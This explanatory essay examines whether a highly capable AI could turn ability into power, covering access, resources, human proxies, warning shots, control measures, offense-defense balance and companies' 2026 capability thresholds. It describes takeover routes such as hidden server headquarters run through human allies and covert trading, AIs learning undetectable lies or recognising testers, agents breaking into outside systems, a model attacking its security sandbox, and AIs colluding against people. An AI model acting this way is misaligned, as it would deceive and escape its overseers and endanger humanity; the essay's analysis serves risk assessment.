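An AI that was better at strategy than any human could still control nothing if it ran on a computer with no network connection. To gain power, it would need access to the outside world, resources, people or machines to act for it, and opponents too weak or too slow to stop it. Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial". He estimated a 40% chance that AI systems would permanently disempower nearly all of humanity if they had already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power.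 He estimated about a 5% chance that the whole chain of events would happen by 2070, and raised this to more than 10% a year later.

Access may be the easiest part, because people grant it voluntarily. An assistant is more useful if it can read a company's email, change its software and pay its bills. Karnofsky expects businesses to run AI systems in huge numbers for profit, and eventually to let them operate robots and military drones. An AI could also break in. In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing entered outside organisations' real computer systems.

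An AI could get money by stealing it, investing, selling services or winning over a rich supporter. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on the social network X. Truth Terminal couldn't legally own anything, and its human creator managed its affairs. Karnofsky thinks AIs could use such allies to set up a "headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build equipment. The authorities might find it hard to recognise the threat, because the property would legally belong to a person. Some resources are much harder to hide or buy, such as a factory for advanced chips, which costs billions of dollars.

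The AI would then need people or machines to do physical work. Robots that can handle unfamiliar objects are still slow, so for now it would have to pay, deceive, persuade or threaten people, who can refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. How much this limits the AI depends on the plan, since releasing a dangerous virus might take a few accomplices while occupying a country would take an army.

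How well people could resist an AI depends on them as much as on the AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer whom Carlsmith cites, calls an ability far above the human level a "supercapability" and reserves "superpower" for one that gives its owner supremacy over rivals. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", in which people catch weaker systems lying or trying to escape. These could lead to recalls, new laws and even bans, as nuclear accidents did in some countries.

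He gives several reasons why warning shots may not be enough. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to tell only lies that nobody detects. More capable systems can better predict which attempts people would notice, so the warnings could stop while the problem remained. Some companies might also carry on despite the warnings, just as governments have still not stopped global warming, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. An AI that gained influence peacefully, by providing goods and services people wanted, might not alarm anyone.

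### Can a weakness cancel out a strength?

When a plan requires several abilities, an AI's chance of success can depend mostly on its worst one. For example, an AI that was excellent at designing viruses but couldn't keep a secret might never get as far as making one. Suppose a plan has five independent steps, and an AI would succeed at four of them 95% of the time and at the fifth 5% of the time. The whole plan would work about 4% of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.05). Perfecting the four strong skills would raise this only to 5%, while improving the weak one to 50% would raise it to 41%.

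One reader of *Superintelligence 8* imagined a program that could only trade shares but did it so well that it came to own a large part of the world. Another replied that the world would permanently close its stock markets before it let a single trader become so dominant. This reply is convincing if people can see who is buying. A program that traded through thousands of apparently unrelated companies might own a great deal before anyone noticed, but it would then be good at concealment as well as trading.

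A weakness matters less if the AI can get around it. It could hire a chemist to do laboratory work, copy another program's skill, or choose a plan that avoids the step it is bad at. People planning defences don't have that choice, because they have to protect every route an attacker might take.

### Does power come from intelligence?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the debate should be about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because of better knowledge and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they would prevent a loss of control by keeping capable systems from acquiring much power.

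They propose to do this with methods that engineers already use. Each program would have access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers would stop it when it crossed a safety limit, and auditors would check its work. Organisations also tend to give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory.

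These controls would make each step from ability to power harder for an AI. But they work only where people use them, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that when a person must approve every action, either the approval becomes a formality or the system loses out to a faster, less safe one. They think lighter forms of oversight can survive competition. They leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is classified, although ability turns into power most directly in armed forces.

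The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a related reason to doubt that clever individuals are powerful. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that humans came to dominate the planet because they learn from each other and accumulate knowledge over generations. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people lived well. They ate the local nardoo fern but didn't prepare it in the traditional way, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Despite their intelligence, they didn't work out what was wrong with their food. Henrich also cites tests in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space and quantity but were far better at learning from a demonstration.

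The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a similar objection to Bostrom, who says that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Davis points out that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom compares a supercomputer and a person to a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since the elephant has a far larger brain but doesn't rule the mouse.

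Like Chollet's argument about surroundings, Henrich's is weaker when applied to machines trained on much of what people have written. If people became powerful by passing on knowledge, a system that can copy it exactly might become even more powerful. Carlsmith adds that AIs can form organisations and invent technology as people do. They would lack knowledge that nobody has recorded. Written instructions for cooking nardoo could leave out the step that matters, and many laboratory techniques have the same problem.

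Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a much more intelligent opponent would find ways to win that people can't foresee. Someone who plays the chess program Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. They also compare people facing superintelligence to Aztecs who saw Spanish ships arrive and could not have guessed what guns would do.

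Both comparisons show that one doesn't have to describe a takeover in detail to think it possible, but they also support the other side. A chess game starts with equal forces. If Stockfish had only its king and pawns against a full set of pieces, a competent amateur would beat it, so skill makes up for a lack of resources only to a point. The Spanish commander Hernán Cortés took over an empire with a few hundred soldiers and better technology, but only because tens of thousands of local allies fought for him and a smallpox epidemic had weakened the defenders.

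### Defenders will have AI too

AI that helps attackers will also help the people they attack. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders often to benefit more, because they can search their own systems for flaws and fix them before anyone else finds them. Google, for example, has added language models to tools that test open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs. Defenders can also examine the internal workings of a suspect AI, which may help them detect deception.

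How much this helps depends on how many flaws there are. Suppose a program has 1,000, the defenders repair 95% of them, and an attacker working independently finds 10% of the original 1,000. On average, about five of the flaws the attacker finds will still work, and the chance of finding at least one that works is better than 99%. If the program had only 20 flaws originally, that chance would be about 10%. If both sides used the same AI, they would tend to find the same flaws, so defenders who searched first would do better still.

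Other fields favour the attacker more. A new virus could spread around the world within weeks, but a vaccine would take months to develop, make and distribute, even if an AI designed it in an afternoon. To guard against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for dangerous materials.

Karnofsky's more basic reply is that a balance of power protects people only if some of the AIs are on their side, and that if AIs everywhere cooperated against humans, more AIs would make things worse. Such widespread cooperation is a strong assumption, since systems from rival companies would need compatible goals and some way to trust each other. But even a partial failure would weaken the protection. For example, a bank whose defensive AI reported only some of the intrusions it found would be less safe than it believed.

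*AI is not normal technology* argues that, because AI is unlike earlier technologies, the United States and its allies must be especially careful not to slow their own defences while adversaries improve their attacks. But if defenders and attackers both rely on the most capable AI, both have a reason to give it more access and less supervision.

### The thresholds developers use

AI companies have addressed part of this debate with rules for particular fields. Each company describes a dangerous ability, tests new models for it and promises stronger safeguards if a model has it. The tests check whether a model could cause or enable a specific kind of harm, and a model can meet that standard without outperforming the best human.

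| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Findings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Develop working attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions | First applied to a model in February |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Develop such attacks on many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general goal | GPT-6 Astra |
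| Anthropic, CB-1 | Help to make known chemical or biological weapons | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs for a new chemical or biological weapon | Not reached by Mythos 5 or 5.1, in Anthropic's judgement |

*Strengthening cyber resilience* gives OpenAI's definition of the High level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach it. In expert-led tests, Astra had used previously unknown flaws to break out of a well-protected browser and to gain full control of a well-protected operating system.

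These examples are narrower than the definition, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so outsiders have to trust OpenAI's overall judgement. The company had some reason not to exaggerate, because the finding meant it had to delay parts of the release and restrict the model's most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers. But the finding also advertised how capable the model was.

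OpenAI says its safeguards must handle both malicious users and a model that takes unauthorised action on its own. It therefore tested whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none, so greater ability didn't bring more misbehaviour in this case. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and Carlsmith's warning applies to it, because a more capable model may also be better at recognising what its testers want to see.

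Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, puts Mythos 5 above the first chemical and biological threshold and below the second (CB-2). It calls the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also placed the later Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, notes that this conclusion depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test that its reviewers knew of dated from May.

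According to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Anthropic said in September that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer say this of its current models. Even a model that reached CB-2 would supply only expertise. The team using it would still need a laboratory, materials and a way to avoid detection, which is why the threshold refers to teams that already have resources.

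The companies' thresholds cover only some of Bostrom's superpowers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 assesses chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research (which corresponds to intelligence amplification), and the risk of serious misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025, about a year before AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation later in 2025. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold for strategy or for making money. Many customers buy these systems to make money, so a useful test would have to distinguish an AI that earns money for its owner from one that accumulates resources for itself.
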